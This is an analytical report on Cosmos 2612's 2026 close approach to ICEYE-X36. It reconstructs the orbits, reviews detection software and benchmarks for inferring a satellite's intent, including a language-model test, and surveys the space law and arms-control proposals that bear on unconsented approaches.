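The two latest starting points fall after Cosmos 2612 had arrived, so coasting reproduces the encounter, as expected. The results from all the earlier starting points rule out natural drift by a wide margin. At 2.08 days, Cosmos 2612 was midway through its approach to X36, and without a braking burn it would have passed X36 and ended up about 660 km away. Had it coasted from the starting points at 3.21 or 5.33 days, it would have stayed about 340 km away.

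Removing X36's burns made almost no difference from any starting point. The manoeuvre-detection software flagged some small events for X36, but the largest was 0.68 m/s and they were no more frequent in September and October than before. They may have been minor adjustments or noise in the data.

Adding up the changes of orbit gives the cost. Cosmos 2612 used at least 174 to 180 m/s of delta-v from May onwards:

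- about 117 m/s to match X36's plane in May
- 25.5 m/s to climb on 30 September
- 4 m/s for a small change of tilt on 7 October
- 26.8 m/s to come back down on 10 to 12 October
- 5.7 m/s to close in, hold position and leave.

These are minimum figures because several burns between two TLEs look like one. Apart from the small adjustment of 7 October, the last part of the approach, which caused all the alarm, used by far the least fuel.

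Cosmos 2612 spent 41.4 hours within 5 km of X36, including 14.6 hours within 1 km. At the closest approach, the satellites were moving at about 0.08 m/s relative to each other, or less than 300 m an hour. Both durations could be off by several hours. The two periods end at the same minute, 07:38 UTC on 18 October, although a satellite moving that slowly would need many hours to get from 1 km to 5 km. The reconstruction probably switched to a new TLE at that minute, after a burn. The 5 km period also begins one minute after a new TLE. Even with errors of several hours, the satellites clearly stayed close together for more than a day.

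The departure was also deliberate. If both satellites had coasted from the two latest starting points, they would have stayed within 5 km of each other for 75 to 95 hours.

### Rules changed after the first run

Buitrago Montenegro set the decision rules before running the analysis on real data, but revised two of them after seeing the result. The first run had already shown that the encounter required manoeuvres, though it did not identify which satellite was responsible.

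One of the faulty rules attributed the encounter to whichever satellite had flagged manoeuvres, but the software flagged small events for both, which made the rule inconclusive. Buitrago Montenegro replaced it with the test that lets each satellite coast in turn. The other rule required the manoeuvres to have brought the satellites closer than they would otherwise have been, judged from every starting point. It could not have been met, because from three of those points the margin for error was larger than the predicted distance. The new version compares the time spent within 5 km and uses only the two starting points where the data allow an answer, at 3.21 and 5.33 days.

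Changing the rules after seeing the outcome is a well-known way to get a wanted answer, and Buitrago Montenegro acknowledges that it weakens the attribution. Several checks were meant to compensate. The verdict stayed the same for all 18 combinations of stricter and looser settings. The method did not mistake either of the 55 km passes in early October for a sustained approach. It also gave the right answer in seven simulated encounters, four natural and three caused by one satellite's burns, although the simulated orbits had less noise than real ones.

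None of this gives a false-alarm rate, which would require running the method on many unrelated pairs of satellites. In this case, though, the attribution hardly depends on the rules. Cosmos 2612 moved up and down by 47 km within two weeks while X36 stayed on its slowly sinking orbit, so Cosmos 2612 almost certainly caused the meeting.

Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper, did not dispute it either. Its report *Российский военный спутник "Космос-2612" догнал аппарат ICEYE-X36, который шпионит для Украины* (2026) describes a series of purposeful manoeuvres that took Cosmos 2612 to ICEYE-X36, a satellite that "spies for Ukraine". The report relies on a military news channel that cites independent observers, so it is not an official admission.

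### How close did they come?

Buitrago Montenegro's reconstruction puts the closest approach at 06:33 UTC on 18 October, with a computed distance of 39 m. That figure is almost meaningless on its own because the TLEs behind it were 2 and 13 hours old, and at that age the error in the relative position can reach 0.75 km. The data show only that the satellites were less than 0.79 km apart, with 95 per cent confidence.

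Many news reports said the satellites came within 26 m of each other. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) took the figure from Orbital Radar, a tracking website that computes close passes automatically. The website's page *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* dates the pass to 16:07 UTC on 19 October. Cosmos 2612 had been moving away for more than a day by then, according to Buitrago Montenegro's timeline. The website probably predicted the pass from orbits published before the retreat. Its data also have kilometre-scale errors, according to the same page.

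Langbroek estimated that the satellites were between 26 and 470 m apart at 01:35 UTC on 18 October, Meduza reported, so the 26 m figure is the lower end of his range. Buitrago Montenegro's reconstruction puts them 650 m apart at that moment, which is within the margin of error. Public data can therefore neither confirm nor rule out a distance of 26 m.

Better sensors narrowed the range of distance estimates only a little. LeoLabs, which has its own radars, concluded that Cosmos 2612 had deliberately manoeuvred into "extreme proximity" (Jewett, 2026, *Russian Satellite Maneuvered Within ‘Extreme Proximity’ of Iceye Satellite, LeoLabs Reports*). It estimated the distance at about 500 m during part of the encounter, but said that repeated burns and the viewing angle made this uncertain. The imaging company Vantor photographed Cosmos 2612 from orbit when it was just over 1 km from X36, though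 Space Scout notes that this may not have been the closest point. The photograph still confirms the encounter without relying on TLEs.

Public tracking has other limits. Nobody can calculate a proper collision probability from TLEs, since they have no stated uncertainty. A small burn can look much like the change in air drag when a satellite turns. Even the name Cosmos 2612 is presumed, because outside analysts matched Russia's names to the catalogued objects. The United States also leaves some satellites' orbits out of Space-Track's public catalogue for national security reasons, so nobody can use the catalogue to reconstruct those satellites' approaches.

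### Consent, contact and purpose

The track does not show whether ICEYE agreed to the visit. An invited servicer could have flown the same path to inspect X36, and X36's operators would have had good reason to keep it still. They might equally have kept it still without agreeing to the visit, because they had little propellant or decided that dodging was riskier. The evidence about consent comes from what people said. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* calls the operation nonconsensual, as does Langbroek. Modrzewski's statement that ICEYE moved X36 after the first approaches also suggests that ICEYE had not agreed. Together with the war and ICEYE's work for Ukraine, these statements make consent very unlikely, and it is reasonable to call the visit an unconsented approach.

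Contact is harder to rule out. Tracking data show no jolt to X36's orbit, which makes a hard collision unlikely, but a gentle touch, a blinding laser or a few hours of jamming would leave no trace in the orbit. SatNOGS's *ICEYE-X36*, an entry in a satellite database run by radio amateurs, still listed the satellite as operational in early December, with a newly updated orbit. This confirms that X36 was still in orbit, but it is little evidence about the condition of its radar, and only ICEYE could confirm whether that works as before.

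The fullest Russian explanation comes from Yuri Knutov, a historian of the air defence forces, in a commentary for Российская газета. He says an inspector satellite checks whether a "commercial" satellite is really what its owner claims. It can photograph undeclared antennas, intercept the target's signals to the ground and learn how much propellant the target has by watching it react. Knutov also calls the approach a tool of deterrence. He writes that any company that helps to spy on Russia should expect compulsory inspection of its satellites.

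The first half of this explanation is unconvincing, because ICEYE was hiding very little. It advertises its satellites' military uses and announced its agreement with Ukraine. Deterrence fits the facts better. It also fits what the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the United Nations in 2022, that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets. Knutov is a commentator and does not speak for the defence ministry, but his explanation is evidence of how a Russian government newspaper wanted its readers to see the approach.

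Knutov complains in the same article that Britain is developing a satellite with a robotic arm, "supposedly" for clearing debris, that could just as well remove working satellites. He interprets a Western servicer much as Western analysts interpret Cosmos 2612.

Most Western observers also see a show of force. In Space Scout's view, Russia was demonstrating that it could deliver a weapon to a Western satellite and perhaps trying to scare off other companies. An expert quoted by Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, saw a demonstration of "military prowess" to which Ukraine could not respond. According to Kommersant, Belinda Marchand of Slingshot Aerospace named observation and preparation for interference as other possible aims. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian space analyst, told The Insider that Russia would not attack X36 directly because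 the United States would treat this as aggression. His reasoning is weaker than his conclusion because he describes the satellite as Pentagon property.

Some commentary made the approach sound more violent than it was. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) says the Russian satellite "speeds towards" its target. Relative to X36, the satellite covered most of the last 430 km at about 4 m/s, a relaxed cycling pace, and then slowed down.

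The track makes some purposes less likely. Russia did not try to ram X36, since Cosmos 2612 had many chances and braked instead. The visit was also short for an operator who wanted to collect or block X36's data for months, as Luch seems to do with communications satellites. That counts somewhat against Suess's favoured motive, though a brief trial of jamming or interception would fit. About 26 orbits alongside X36 would have been enough to photograph it in different light, rehearse an attack, or show that Russia could carry one out. A single visit could have served all of these purposes.

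Lawyers and commentators also disagree about whether the approach was legal, but that question turns on treaties and not on the track.

### How much warning did the track give?

Cosmos 2612 matched X36's orbital plane five months before coming within 5 km of it. It began its approach manoeuvres 16 days before reaching that distance, took up its waiting position about four days before, and started the final run about a day and a half before. At each step, the evidence of a deliberate approach grew stronger, but less time remained to respond.

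In May, McDowell's test was whether a Russian satellite kept a steady distance of a few hundred kilometres from X36. Cosmos 2612 first came close to meeting it on about 13 October, three days before it arrived. The test was good for deciding whether a satellite was already following X36, but it could not detect preparation. Langbroek's test, whether Russian satellites were also in the orbital planes of other ICEYE satellites, would have given even less warning because Russia needed only one target. The Insider reports that Cosmos 2609 came within 2.5 km of another ICEYE satellite in May, but this could have been a chance crossing, since their relative speed is not given.

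The sceptics had a point about coincidence. If the orbital planes of ICEYE's roughly 54 active satellites were scattered at random around the Earth, another randomly placed plane would have about a one in four chance of lying within one degree of at least one of them. But Cosmos 2612 matched X36's plane to within 0.05 degrees after its May burn, and the chance of a match that close to any of them would be only about 1.5 per cent. The real odds are harder to work out because some ICEYE satellites share a plane, and analysts would also have noticed a close match with many other Western satellites.

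The timing of the burn was a further clue. When Cosmos 2612 reached orbit, its plane was about 3 degrees from X36's. Because the two planes were tilted differently, the Earth's equatorial bulge rotated them at slightly different rates, closing the gap by about 0.11 degrees a day. Cosmos 2612 waited four weeks, until the planes differed almost only in tilt, and then removed that difference. Matching the planes at the start would have required a velocity change of about 400 m/s instead of 117. Buitrago Montenegro thinks this use of the Earth's bulge was probably deliberate but has not proved it.

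An ordinary correction would not explain the burn well either. Many observation satellites use sun-synchronous orbits, which keep a fixed angle to the Sun and require a tilt of about 97.6 degrees at this altitude. Cosmos 2612 went past that to 97.86 degrees, close to X36's 97.84.

Anyone could have made these calculations in late May, although hindsight makes it easier to know which ones to try. They would have supported Gillinger over the sceptics on whether X36 was a target. They would not have shown what Russia meant to do there or answered Hendrickx's question of why it sent five satellites, which is still open. By late October the other four had made no similarly close approach, though they remained roughly aligned with X36's plane.

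How seriously an operator should take a plane match depends on how often such matches lead to a close approach, and no one has published that figure. Cosmos 2542 matched the plane of USA 245 and repeatedly passed it at distances of tens of kilometres, but apparently came no closer. Cosmos 2612 matched the plane of X36 and came within a kilometre. If most matches end without a close approach, an operator who treats every one as an attack will waste propellant and may start a needless dispute. Michael Traut, the head of Germany's space command, has warned that forcing commercial satellites to dodge can itself shorten their lives, so overreacting could give Russia some of what it wants.

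An operator can take precautions after a plane match without treating it as an attack. In May, ICEYE could have paid for more frequent tracking of the five satellites and decided in advance how to respond if one of them came closer to X36. Both steps make sense even if the match was probably chance. Publicly accusing Russia of preparing an attack would have required much better evidence, which even the October track does not provide.

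## Can software infer intent from behaviour?

In May 2026, experienced analysts looked at the same orbits and disagreed about whether Cosmos 2612 was heading for ICEYE-X36. Software can compare far more pairs of satellites than analysts can, and several research groups have tried to use it to infer intent as well.

"Intent" can mean the immediate aim of a manoeuvre, such as reaching another satellite, or the purpose of the visit. Software can often work out the immediate aim from the motion. The purpose may not be clear from the motion, because a spacecraft that has come to repair a satellite may move in exactly the same way as one that has come to disable it.

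### Scoring manoeuvres by rules

The earliest of these methods applies fixed rules to a satellite's behaviour. At a 2022 conference on space surveillance, Kelecy and colleagues proposed inferring intent from how a satellite behaves during an approach. According to Buitrago Montenegro, their categories include "provocative behaviour", an adversarial approach that either physically threatens another satellite or gathers information about it. An analyst can partly judge a physical threat from distance and speed, but needs other evidence to tell whether a satellite is gathering information, because doing so does not affect its orbit.

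One way to infer intent is with a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that updates how likely each explanation is as evidence is added. *Developments for the Characterization of Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, a Virginia Tech thesis, uses one to combine a spacecraft's relative motion with its equipment and surrounding conditions. The thesis also examines how much uncertainty the network can handle before its assessments become invalid, but it offers only a proof of concept.

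*Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) is a student project from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, hosted on US Space Command's website. It describes a program that predicts when two satellites will be closest, then estimates separate probabilities of collision, jamming, grappling and attack with directed energy, such as a laser. For jamming, the program checks whether the approaching satellite has a jammer that works on the right frequencies, then considers distance and alignment.

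The students considered two ways of judging hostility from distance. One surrounded the protected satellite with nested cubes, each assigned its own level of hostility. The other used a single sphere and classed any satellite inside it as hostile. They chose the sphere because it was simpler and treated all directions equally.

These calculations are useful for estimating whether a satellite could do harm from its position, but they don't establish its intent. The sphere rule would have classed MEV-1 as hostile when it came to dock with Intelsat 901, but not a Luch satellite eavesdropping from just outside the sphere. The program met its target of 80 per cent accuracy in inferring intent, but on generated test data. Operators can also adjust the weight of each indicator, which makes the program flexible but lets a suspicious operator turn that suspicion into a number that looks objective.

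### Training a classifier on pairs of orbits

A classifier learns from examples rather than following written rules. Kwon and Yoon (2026) argue in *PairWatch* that most existing detectors fail because they examine one satellite at a time. Viewed alone, a passive target shows nothing unusual, and the visitor's burns can look routine. Their detector, also called PairWatch, examines how two satellites move relative to each other.

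The threat model assumes an adversary who controls a manoeuvrable satellite and wants to keep it close to someone else's target, either to collect signals or to send a political message. It does not include sabotage as a motive. The defender sees only public two-line element sets (TLEs), and the adversary cannot stop the tracking that produces them.

For each pair, the software calculates four quantities every hour for 14 days, which gives 336 sets of values:

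- the distance between the satellites
- the rate at which that distance is changing
- their relative speed
- the angle between their orbital planes.

Kwon and Yoon left the distance out of all their reported results. An adversary can choose how far away to wait, and some harmless pairs of satellites fly closer together than the Russian inspectors in the test did.

A neural network then learns to reproduce these records, and PairWatch gives a high score to records that it reproduces badly. To do this, the network has to learn which hours in the two weeks belong together. Kwon and Yoon guide it with a formula for the expected strength of the link between hours t and t′:

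P ∝ exp[ −(t − t′)²/σ² − α‖g − g′‖²/β² ]

The first term links hours that are close in time. The second links hours with similar relative motion, where g and g′ describe the motion at the two hours. σ and β control how quickly the links fade, and α controls the weight of the second term. Because g includes the size of each quantity without its sign, closing at a given speed and receding at the same speed are treated as partly alike. An inspection usually includes both, so the formula helps the network connect the arrival with the departure.

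The labels come from two sources. Eleven windows show documented close approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, which Kwon and Yoon class as adversarial based on published threat assessments. Another 100 show simulated approaches modelled on those cases. The real cases appeared only in the final test. The paper is unclear about whether the network saw simulated approaches during training, because one passage describes a training set of only harmless pairs and another mentions simulated approaches in it.

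The real cases have a more serious problem. Kwon and Yoon describe them as encounters between Russian inspector satellites: Cosmos 2542 and 2543 in one group, and Cosmos 2519, 2521 and 2523 in the other. If so, Russia owned both satellites in every pair, and none of the pairs fits a threat model in which the target belongs to someone else. Kwon and Yoon probably chose these cases because the public catalogue omits the orbits of some American intelligence satellites, but the choice means that the labels do not mark hostility.

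### What PairWatch detected

PairWatch scored all 11 real approaches higher than any of the 82 routine cases, which included station-keeping burns and neighbouring satellites in the same constellation. A single threshold could therefore separate the two groups, which was not possible with any of the other eight methods. A standard detector that analysed one satellite at a time did worse than guessing on the real approaches.

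A traditional rule of thumb, which looks for a large swing from closing to receding between two satellites, also failed. An inspector that has matched its target's orbit produces a smaller swing than almost any harmless pair of satellites.

Kwon and Yoon drew 1,000 random samples from the 93 cases and found the same clean separation in every one. This was guaranteed, because every approach outscores every routine case in the full set and so must also do so in any sample drawn from it. The resampling therefore does not support their conclusion that the result is not an accident of small numbers.

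Kwon and Yoon expect a full scan to produce no false alarms, but their test is too small to support that. Even if the 82 routine cases were typical of the catalogue, zero false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. A full scan would compare about 6,000 objects in LEO with ten neighbours each, or 60,000 pairs, and a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean more than 2,000 false alarms.

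PairWatch did little better than guessing on TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two radar satellites that fly in formation and come within about 120 m of each other. The distance between them shrinks and grows on every orbit, much as it does during an inspection. Kwon and Yoon conclude that, at the precision of two-line element sets (TLEs), only the purpose of the mission could distinguish formation flying from inspection, and that the tracks do not contain this information.

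PairWatch also raised an alarm when SJ-21 approached the dead navigation satellite that it later towed away. Kwon and Yoon present this as a success because the network was trained on Russian satellites in LEO and still detected a Chinese approach in GEO. The alarm was correct as a detection of a close approach, but false as a sign of hostility, because China owned both satellites and was removing debris.

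The detector would probably give less warning than an analyst could. The angle between the orbital planes added little to its average scores, although without it no single threshold separated the real approaches from the routine cases. For Cosmos 2612, that angle was the earliest clue, five months before the visit. A program that looks for satellites that stay close together within a two-week window is better suited to detecting a visit that has begun than to predicting one.

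### Adding radio signals

Radio measurements, such as signal strength, can help where motion is ambiguous. Boumeftah and Karabulut Kurt (2025), in *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features*, simulated 3,600 encounters with a communications satellite in GEO, each 144 minutes long and split equally among benign, covert and threatening behaviour. Classification was 69 per cent accurate with motion alone, 68 per cent with radio measurements alone, and 94.67 per cent with both.

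The improvement is large, and it makes sense that interference is stronger evidence of intent when a satellite has just moved into position to cause it. But the simulation assigned each class its own pattern of manoeuvres and jamming. Visiting satellites jammed about 6 per cent of the time in the benign class, 20 per cent in the covert class and 77 per cent in the threatening class. The classifier therefore learned to identify the pattern used to generate each scenario. It would also have less evidence for detecting a real eavesdropper, which need not transmit at all.

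### Giving language models the reports

Analysts judge a manoeuvre from the satellite's track, its history, launch announcements and news reports. A large language model can take in all of these, and *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well such models reason about them.

AstroMind has 133 simulated scenarios and 399 questions, of which 66 ask about intent, 92 about threat level and 241 about quantities such as the delta-v of a burn. Liu and colleagues drew up 29 types of behaviour from American military doctrine, technical standards and more than 74 past incidents. They simulated the orbits, adjusted them to fit real telescope measurements, and added sensor errors and gaps in coverage. Each scenario also comes with invented reports, from official statements to social media rumours, some of which contradict one another.

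About half of the intent questions are multiple choice, typically with four explanations for a manoeuvre: station-keeping, a phasing burn, a rendezvous or an anti-satellite attack. For the rest, another language model matches the free-form answer to the list of behaviours, which adds some error.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Intent questions correct | Threat questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
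| Qwen3 | 32 | 67.74% | 49.38% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 64.62% | 59.09% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 56.92% | 46.74% |
| QwQ | 32 | 56.25% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 38.10% | 45.45% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 25.76% | 26.09% |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 19.70% | 18.48% |
| Mistral | 7 | 13.64% | 19.57% |

The table leaves out a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered only a quarter of the questions. The model that scored highest on intent got just under half of the threat questions right, while the model that scored highest on threat came fourth on intent. The language model that graded the explanations rated GPT-OSS's the best, but GPT-OSS led on neither task.

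The gap between the top two models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, is smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues excluded questions that a model left blank, and the percentages suggest that both models answered 42 questions correctly, Qwen3 out of 62 and GPT-OSS out of 65. With so few questions, the margin of error on either score is about 12 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

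Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these sizes because larger models would be hard to run on a satellite. The results therefore do not measure the strongest systems available in 2026, which are far more capable. An analyst on the ground does not need a model that fits on a satellite. The researchers also did not test human experts on the same questions, so the 68 per cent result cannot be compared with a trained analyst's performance.

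A stronger model would very likely score higher, partly because Liu and colleagues wrote the invented reports to contain enough information to support a conclusion. Real evidence is not always sufficient. For example, the public evidence about Cosmos 2612 in May 2026 may not have been enough to settle its purpose, however well a model or an analyst reasoned about it.

### Who decides which cases are hostile?

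The labels used to train these programs came from simulations or analysts' judgement, not from the orders operators actually gave. If the analysts who compile threat assessments tend to distrust Russian satellites, a classifier trained on their lists will be biased towards labelling those satellites as threats, and its agreement with the analysts will look like accuracy.

Simulated labels have a different weakness, because a model may score well by recognising the simulator's style. This appears to have happened in Kwon and Yoon's own results, where an older network, LSTM-AD, had the highest overall score of all the methods. Its lead came from distinguishing simulated approaches from formation flying. When Kwon and Yoon removed that one comparison, LSTM-AD fell from first to last among the four neural networks. A high score on AstroMind or on the radio simulations could come from a similar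 shortcut, and only tests on real encounters would reveal it.

Better labels exist for harmless approaches, because operators have published the purpose and timeline of missions such as ADRAS-J and MEV-1. Buitrago Montenegro recommends checking detection methods against such operations, and Kwon and Yoon list MEV-1's docking as a case for future testing. If their method raised an alarm at that docking, they would have to decide whether the detector is meant to flag all close approaches or only hostile ones, because the alarm would be wrong only in the second case.

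Confirmed hostile approaches are much harder to find than examples of servicing, because no attack of this kind is publicly known and the spying cases are based on inference. Researchers can therefore collect real examples of servicing but have to imagine most of what an attack would look like.

An attacker can also imitate a servicer by announcing a servicing mission, approaching slowly and pausing at the usual holding points. AstroMind does not test deliberate deception. PairWatch's code and test cases are public, so an attacker could test a planned route against it. PairWatch might also miss a single fast pass, because the simulated approaches cover only long visits.

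*Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory*, by He, Brown and colleagues, applies game theory, the study of choices by players who respond to one another. This approach could matter if a satellite behaves harmlessly until it turns threatening at a moment the defender cannot predict. The defender cannot determine when to raise the alert from any amount of data on the harmless period, because a patient attacker and an honest visitor look the same until the switch.

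Imitation does cost the attacker speed, so software that only forced attackers to behave like servicers would still be of some use.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose that a detector had perfect labels and faced no deception. It could still mislead its users if hostile approaches were rare. As an illustration, assume that 1 approach in 1,000 is hostile and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the approach is hostile or harmless. These are invented figures. Among 100,000 approaches, the results would be:

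| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All approaches | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2 per cent. The detector wrongly flags one harmless approach in 20, but there are so many harmless approaches that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless approach in 1,000.

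The true base rate depends on what counts as an approach. If every close pass counts, harmless approaches are extremely common. Gizmodo, citing a study by Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), reports that satellites in the densest part of SpaceX's Starlink constellation come within 1 km of another object every 11 minutes, or about 48,000 times a year. But a simple check of relative speed would exclude the fast passes.

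Du, Tian and Izhikevich (2026) applied stricter conditions, searching the public catalogue from 2020 to 2025 for satellites that shared nearly the same orbital plane, came close and stayed close. They found only "a small number" of unexplained cases between satellites of different countries, according to Buitrago Montenegro, who does not give the count. An unexplained approach may still be harmless, and the catalogue omits some military satellites, so the search does not provide a rate of hostile approaches. It does suggest that prolonged, unexplained approaches between satellites of different countries are rare enough for people to examine each one.

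Filtering the cases this way would make alarms more reliable. If 1 in 10 of the remaining approaches were hostile, 68 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But the detector would probably no longer be right 95 per cent of the time, because a filter removes the easy harmless cases first and leaves those that closely resemble an inspection. PairWatch's trouble with TanDEM-X suggests that software does much worse on these.

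### What a weak alarm is good for

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response is cheap. In the illustration, an operator who investigated every alarm would examine about 54 approaches for each hostile one found, compared with 1,000 without the detector. A few extra radar or telescope observations cost little compared with a valuable satellite, and they don't require accusing anyone.

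This is also a realistic use for the current software. Boumeftah and Karabulut Kurt suggest letting simple classifiers trigger more detailed analysis. Kwon and Yoon estimate that PairWatch could scan LEO in about five minutes on one processor core, so it could rank the whole catalogue whenever new orbital data came out. Sensors could then observe the highest-scoring pairs first, since they could not follow up thousands of alarms per scan.

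The follow-up has to provide new information. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, agreement between the two would raise the chance of hostility from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent. Two programs that read the same TLEs would not make independent mistakes, because both would often flag the same harmless pair. A photograph from orbit, a radio measurement by the target's operator or a reliable report about the visitor's equipment would add much more.

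More drastic responses, such as dodging or sending a bodyguard satellite to block the approaching spacecraft, need a higher standard of evidence. If a satellite reacted automatically to every alarm in the illustration, about 98 of every 100 reactions would be to a harmless approach.

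## What do space law and arms control proposals say about close approaches?

No treaty sets a minimum distance between satellites or forbids one country's spacecraft from approaching another's. The relevant law comes from three space treaties and the Charter of the United Nations. The newest of these dates from 1975, about 45 years before MEV-1 docked with Intelsat 901. Governments have discussed the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) since 1978, but they still disagree over whether to ban weapons there or regulate conduct.

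### The treaties in force

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to use, so a satellite has no equivalent of territorial waters around it. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but does not cover conventional ones. A satellite armed with a harpoon or an explosive charge would not break Article IV just by being in orbit.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. The US government is therefore responsible for Northrop Grumman's servicing vehicles as well as its own satellites. The treaty makes no exception for software, so a state would almost certainly still be responsible for a burn chosen by the onboard computer.

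Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and going into space does not change who owns it. Both rules still apply after a satellite stops working. Space law has no counterpart to salvage at sea, where a rescuer can claim a reward for saving an abandoned ship. A company that wants to remove a foreign rocket stage needs permission even if the stage has drifted for decades.

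Two duties in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty matter for close approaches. States must act with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other parties, and they must consult before any planned activity that they have reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference with others' peaceful activities. A state that fears interference from another state's plans can also request consultations. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) lists this right among the existing tools for checking conduct in space. The treaty defines neither "due regard" nor "harmful interference".

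Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground regardless of fault, but it pays for damage in orbit only if the other side can show fault. If a servicer broke a foreign satellite's solar panel because of a known, uncorrected software bug, like the one in DART's receiver, the victim would have a good case. No such claim arose from the DART incident because both satellites were American and the convention does not cover harm to a launching state's own nationals.

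Several states can be liable for one servicer. Under the convention, a launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. An American company had MEV-1 launched on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so all three countries could have faced a claim if it had wrecked someone else's satellite. But the convention offers little recourse against a satellite that only eavesdrops, because it defines damage as death, injury or harm to property. Its fault rule is also largely untried. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither government pursued a claim.

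The Registration Convention of 1975 requires states to give the United Nations a satellite's launch details, basic orbit and "general function", but only "as soon as practicable", and they need not report later manoeuvres. Russia usually registers its military satellites as serving its defence ministry, a description that doesn't help other states interpret an approach. Article VI is more useful because it requires countries with tracking networks to help, as far as they can, when a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its satellite or may be hazardous. A small country could use this to learn whose spacecraft was beside its satellite, but the spacecraft's owner would not have to explain the approach.

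The United Nations Charter applies in orbit too. It bans the threat or use of force between states and preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. Wrecking a foreign satellite would very probably count as a use of force, but it is much less clear when flying close to one becomes a threat.

### Does an unconsented approach break the law?

The legal scholar Berfin Deniz Çabuk, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Shadows in Orbit* (2025), reads due regard as a responsibility to avoid manoeuvres that endanger or destabilise another state's satellites. On this view, a state arguably breaches both due regard and the duty to consult if its satellite manoeuvres close to a foreign one without notice and could physically interfere with it.

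Çabuk's example is weaker than the argument. Russia launched Cosmos 2588 in May 2025 into nearly the same orbital plane as the American reconnaissance satellite USA 338, but satellites in the same plane can be far apart. The suspicion that Cosmos 2588 carries a weapon also rests partly on Russia's silence about its mission. Cosmos 2612 is a better test because it spent more than a day within a few kilometres of ICEYE-X36, apparently without prior notice.

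But GCSP's *Space Security Dialogue*, a summary of a discussion at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, records that some participants thought the bar for consultations under Article IX was high. Harmful interference is hard to prove, and governments hesitate to accuse allies or to invite accusations in return. Participants also noted that states had no agreed practice to guide interpretation, and one suggestion was to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

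States' conduct in orbit also counts against a strict reading. The United States, Russia and China have all approached foreign satellites without notice. If the United States argued that Cosmos 2612 broke the law merely by coming close, it would struggle to defend its own GSSAP inspectors. France called Luch's behaviour espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit in peacetime. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) lists a commitment to refrain from non-consensual approaches among possible voluntary measures, which suggests that the foundation does not think existing law settles the matter.

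How a spacecraft approaches probably matters more than distance alone. A path that risked a collision would be hard to reconcile with due regard, even if the operator only wanted a photograph. An operator that gave notice and kept to passively safe paths would have a much better defence. The duty to consult is harder to apply because it depends on what the approaching state expected to happen. If Russia planned only to look at X36, it could say that it foresaw no interference, and no one could disprove that from the orbital track.

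Çabuk also sets out the test for a threat of force. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. The Woomera Manual, a guide to military space law by legal experts, adds that a threat requires conduct that signals an intention to use force unlawfully, and that a capability alone is not enough. Whether conduct signals that intention depends on context, including proximity, timing and political tension.

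Context makes the case against Cosmos 2612 stronger than the case against most satellites that make close approaches. Russia was at war with one of ICEYE's customers and had already called commercial satellites used in the war potential targets. But Russia issued no public demand or warning with the approach, and its only detailed justification came from a commentator, so a lawyer could reasonably argue either way.

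Under the laws of war, a privately owned satellite can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. Russia could argue that X36 qualifies, although attacking an American company's property would raise separate questions about force against a country outside the war. Governments disagree about whether to discuss these laws at all. A United Nations group of experts from 24 governments recorded the split in a report adopted in August 2024 and reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025). Some experts said that the laws of war apply in space and that restating them does not legitimise force. Others said that raising them in talks on preventing an arms race would legitimise it.

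### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China want to close the gap that Article IV leaves for conventional weapons. In 2008 they introduced a draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body that works by consensus. The draft, which they revised in 2014, would ban states from placing weapons in outer space and from threatening or using force against objects there. The conference has never agreed to start formal negotiations on it.

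The 2008 text defines a weapon in outer space as a device "specially produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of objects" in space, on the Earth or in the atmosphere. The 2014 revision drops the word "specially" but still defines a weapon by what it was produced or converted to do.

MEV-1 is not a weapon under this definition, because Northrop Grumman built it to keep satellites working. If a controller ordered it to seize a foreign satellite and turn that satellite's antennas away from the Earth, whether MEV-1 became a weapon would depend on what "converted" means. If conversion requires a physical change, an unmodified servicer would not count as a weapon even when misused. If new software or new orders are enough, any servicer could become a weapon between two passes over a ground station.

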